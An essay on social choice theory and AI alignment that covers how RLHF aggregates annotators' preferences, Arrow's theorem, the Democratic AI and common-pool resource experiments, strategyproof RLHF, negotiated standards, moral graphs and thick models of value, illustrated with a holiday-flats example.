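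The theorem rules out a method that uses only rankings and meets all of Arrow's conditions. Better information doesn't help, because the theorem applies equally to guesses and to the rankings of people who know exactly how each policy will affect them. In practice people usually give up the independence condition. The Borda count violates that condition, which is why adding a pointless third ticket changed the winner in the travel company's vote.

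But the theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that every disagreement leads to a circle. For example, if nobody ranks quiet hours last, majority voting on the three policies for the flats can't produce a circle. It also doesn't cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences, such as averaging their ratings, but those rules bring back the problem of comparing one person's scale with another's.

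RLHF can also fail in ways that Arrow's theorem doesn't make unavoidable. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which scores responses by adding up weighted features can score response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A. This can happen because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others may mean getting this one wrong. No standard voting rule overrides a unanimous preference in this way. Annotators rarely agree completely in practice, but a method that can override them when they do is hard to defend as a way of settling disagreements.

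### The case for social choice theory

Social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's work, studies how to turn many people's preferences or judgments into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it, since training on many people's feedback aggregates their preferences whether or not anyone has chosen a rule for doing so. Developers sometimes change the aggregation rule, apparently without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, replacing annotators' votes with the majority's choice before fitting a reward model turns something like a Borda count into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example with 23 voters, C would go from first place to a three-way tie.

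Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing a rule deliberately will make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to make systems more accurate about facts, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Greater accuracy could help with mistaken forecasts, but it does little for the neighbours, who already agree with the guests about the facts.

They also ask who should give feedback. Ideally, everyone the system affects would give it, with somebody to speak for those who can't, such as small children and animals. Since that is rarely possible, developers could select a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. The result can also include more than one answer. For example, a chatbot could reply to a controversial question with a short list of views chosen to represent what different people think. The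 flats are a harder case because the neighbours hear every guest.

This is a convincing case for choosing the rule openly. The company can use the theory to learn that irrelevant options can change the result under one rule and that another can rank the options in a circle, but not to work out how much a neighbour's sleep matters compared with a guest's holiday.

### Voting after living with the results

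In most of this research, people judge options they haven't experienced. But in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people experience different rules for sharing money before voting on them. They then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win such votes.

In the experiment, groups of four played an online investment game for real money. In each round, every player receives some coins, puts as many as she likes into a common fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the players. One player, the *head*, receives 10 coins every round. The other three, the *tail* players, each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. The researchers assigned these roles at random.

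They started with three rules from political philosophy:

- *Strict egalitarian*: everyone gets an equal share of the fund.
- *Libertarian*: everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- *Liberal egalitarian*: everyone gets a share in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that they put in.

Suppose the head contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and each tail player contributes all 4 of his. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

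| Rule | Paid to the head | Paid to each tail player | Head's total, with the 5 she kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under strict equality, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. Under the libertarian rule, contributions rose, but the head kept her advantage. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head in this example ends up with 8.9 coins but could have kept 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiment, tail players with fewer coins than the head learned to contribute more under this rule, but the heads' contributions stayed about the same.

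To look for a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier versions of the game. These virtual players tended to vote for whichever rule had paid them more relative to the coins they started with. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train another network to divide the fund so as to win the virtual players' votes. They tested the resulting rule with new people and used the data from those games to improve the virtual players.

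The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It therefore compensated players for starting with less and punished those who relied on others' contributions.

In the main tests, each group played ten practice rounds, then ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order. The players then voted for the rule they preferred and played four more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of being used in those rounds equaled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

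| Rival rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

When the starting coins were unequal, the rule trained on selfish players paid mostly the tail players. This could have won a majority, since tail players had three of the four votes, but real head players soon stopped contributing and the tail players lost out too. The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They punished ungenerous head players less than the learned rule did, and gave too little to tail players who contributed a lot from a small income.

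This is good evidence that experience can help a group choose a rule. The players had money at stake and had seen what each rule did, and the statistical tests accounted for the shared experience of the four players in each group. A player who expected equal shares to work well would have watched the fund shrink, so she could correct her forecast about the rule. This gives Dewey a partial answer to the objection about weighing, since people can also judge a way of sharing by its results. But the learned rule's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and in the most unequal groups it got only 47.4% of the vote against that rule, which was not reliably different from an even split.

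Koster and colleagues write that their method spares AI researchers from having to choose an objective for each problem. With it, they didn't have to define a fair division. But they did decide to give every vote equal weight, and they acknowledge that this could let a majority oppress a minority. They consider the danger less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged players are the majority.

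The head was also protected because the others needed her contributions. The neighbours lack this protection because they have nothing to withdraw. If everyone voted on the flats after a month of living with each policy, 100 guests would outvote 40 neighbours. The game also had no outsiders, since everyone the rule affected had a vote.

The setting was narrow in other ways. The players came from the UK and the US, the game took less than half an hour, and they didn't know that an AI system had designed one of the rules. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop policies, and say they are not arguing for government by AI.

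### When earnings and approval disagree

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews several follow-ups. In one, people first played under two versions of a random rule and voted. The researchers trained a new rule on those votes and repeated the process, without using rival rules designed by researchers. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had devised.

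*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, uses a measure of earnings instead of votes. A manager hands out units from a shared pool of up to 200, and four players decide how much to keep and how much to give back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%. If the manager shares the pool equally, players tend to keep too much and the pool runs out. If it gives players units in proportion to what they last gave back, anyone who gives back nothing once gets nothing from then on.

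The researchers trained an AI manager to maximize the players' total earnings. Players earned about 150% more under it than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. It shared widely when the pool was full and favoured generous players when the pool was low. When players gave nothing back, it usually excluded them for only a few rounds. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) draws a similar lesson from simulations, in which purely proportional sharing can trap poorer players while purely equal sharing weakens the incentive to contribute.

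Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula that imitates the AI manager. It divides a fraction (R/200)²² of the pool equally, where R is the pool's current size, and the rest in proportion to what each player gave back. When the pool is full, at 200 units, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units, the formula divides only about 32% equally, and at 180, about 10%.

Players then earned more under a retrained AI manager than under the formula, but their earnings were less equal. They clearly preferred the formula, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers had explained to players how the formula worked but told those with the AI manager only its aim. Still, players' approval didn't simply follow their earnings, so a developer who wants to learn from outcomes has to decide whether to treat approval or earnings as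 the outcome.

### Strategic feedback

The examples so far assume that everyone answers honestly, but people may have a reason not to once they know that their answers will shape a system that affects them. In the example with 23 voters, C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24. If two of the nine voters who like B best dishonestly rank C last instead of second, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins.

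People can misreport outcomes in the same way. A neighbour who lost two nights' sleep could report losing ten, and a host could persuade her guests to say they were in bed by nine. If the company averages the ratings, whoever exaggerates most has the most influence. The computer in Koster and colleagues' investment game recorded every payment, so no one could lie about the results. Their voting procedure also removed any reason to vote dishonestly about the last four rounds. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know a system will learn from their behaviour may try to sway the policy it learns.

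Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate what a developer must give up to make a training method *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can ever do better by misreporting her preferences. In their model, k people compare responses, and the developer wants a system that is best for them on average. They show that existing methods aren't strategyproof, and that with at least one of them a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, she disagrees with everyone else and gets her way by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

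They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k people can do k times worse than the best possible system. It can guarantee at most 10% of the achievable average with ten people, and at most 1% with 100. The proof relies on a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, everyone else hates what that person wants, or both options are nearly worthless to everybody. Because this bound describes only the worst case, it doesn't show how much worse a strategyproof method would do on an ordinary dataset.

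Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. Suppose five people say how much weight an assistant should give to price, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4, but the person who wants 6 can raise it to 6 by answering 16. The median is also 4, and it stays at 4 however much she exaggerates. Their method estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median of each weight, and chooses a policy that does well even on a pessimistic reading of the data. Under some assumptions about the available policies, people have little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best policy as the number of people and comparisons grows.

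But using the median limits the influence of real distress as well as exaggeration. If 100 guests give no weight to quiet and 40 neighbours give it a great deal, the median weight is zero, even if the neighbours are reporting their distress accurately.

Another option is to make people pay for influence. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them. Other researchers have proposed payment rules for RLHF, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Charging the neighbours to complain would also favour whoever has more money.

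The company can check some reports of outcomes. A sound meter in the stairwell would show whether there was a party on Tuesday, though not how badly anyone slept. Nobody can check a ranking this way, so strategic behaviour gives a developer another reason to collect evidence about what happened as well as opinions about it.

### Standards negotiated for each role

Some researchers would rather not add up preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to align assistants with the standards for a good assistant instead. They point out that people's stated preferences may not address the question at issue. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes stories copied from copyrighted books, that doesn't show whether the copying is right once the writers' interests are counted too. A developer might reasonably give copyright holders a veto. To judge whether something is harmful, the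 developer could rely on the people most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know most about its effects.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a single system to satisfy all of humanity's preferences. The calculation would be intractable, and no developer who could realistically build one would have an incentive to make it impartial. They propose many systems, each following standards that the people with a stake in it have negotiated for its role.

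The flats' guests, hosts and neighbours might agree on quiet hours and a limit on the number of nights. They wouldn't need a common scale, because each group only has to prefer the agreement to having none. In the earlier table, the neighbours lose 4 points in total from quiet hours and the guests gain 20, so the guests could probably offer the neighbours something in return, such as a fee for repairs to the building.

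The deal the neighbours can get depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the company would then recommend every flat, they will accept almost any improvement. If it would recommend none, they can hold out for good terms. Somebody has to choose this default before the negotiation starts, and the choice largely determines who does well.

People can revise a negotiated standard in light of its consequences. If the neighbours still can't sleep after a year of quiet hours, they have evidence that the standard isn't working and a reason to reopen the talks, though they may not be able to force anyone to reopen them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the rule a developer uses from the goals it is supposed to serve, so poor results can count against the rule without casting doubt on the goals.

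### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman propose collecting values instead of preferences. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult request and what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, then summarises the answers as a value. Participants also read about a person who moves from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. A "yes" can add an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The values and arrows form a *moral graph*, and developers train the system on the values that the arrows lead to.

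They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. That is a lot of agreement on such topics, but it shows that people liked the procedure, not that anyone fared better after following the resulting advice.

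As the graph is designed, people can revise it only through reflection. They judge whether a change of values sounds wise, and nobody checks what happened to those who made that change. Participants can still draw on their own experience. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it themselves tended to rank highest, although nobody had labelled the women experts. A developer could also invite people back after they have acted on the advice and ask them to judge the same changes of values again.

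### Thick models of value

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend this idea to institutions as well as AI systems. They argue that information about what people care about gets lost as it passes from one organisation to the next. For example, someone's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement on a social media platform, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue. Rankings leave out the reasons behind a choice, and plain text such as "be respectful" lacks the structure to determine how it applies in a new situation.

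Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record why people value something and how their values fit together. Such models should separate values from passing fads and addictions, represent norms that people share, and carry over to situations nobody has discussed. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves speakers free to choose what to say. The comparison makes the limits sound more neutral than they are, because deciding that one person's late nights express friendship and another's express addiction is a value judgment.

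Edelman and colleagues mostly describe people revising their values through reflection and discussion, and want to distinguish changes that people would endorse from those caused by pressure or manipulation. But if people's reasons for their values are recorded, those reasons can also be tested against outcomes. If a community values honesty because it enables trust, evidence about whether honesty enables trust can support or weaken that reason. People hold some values without a further reason of this kind, and could revise those only through reflection.

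Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. In the holiday flats, a thick model might record that the neighbours want quiet because they start work at six, and that the guests want to stay up because they see their friends once a year. The company could then look for flats above a shop that closes at night, which would suit both groups. If there are none, the company still has to decide which group should give way, even though both have good reasons.
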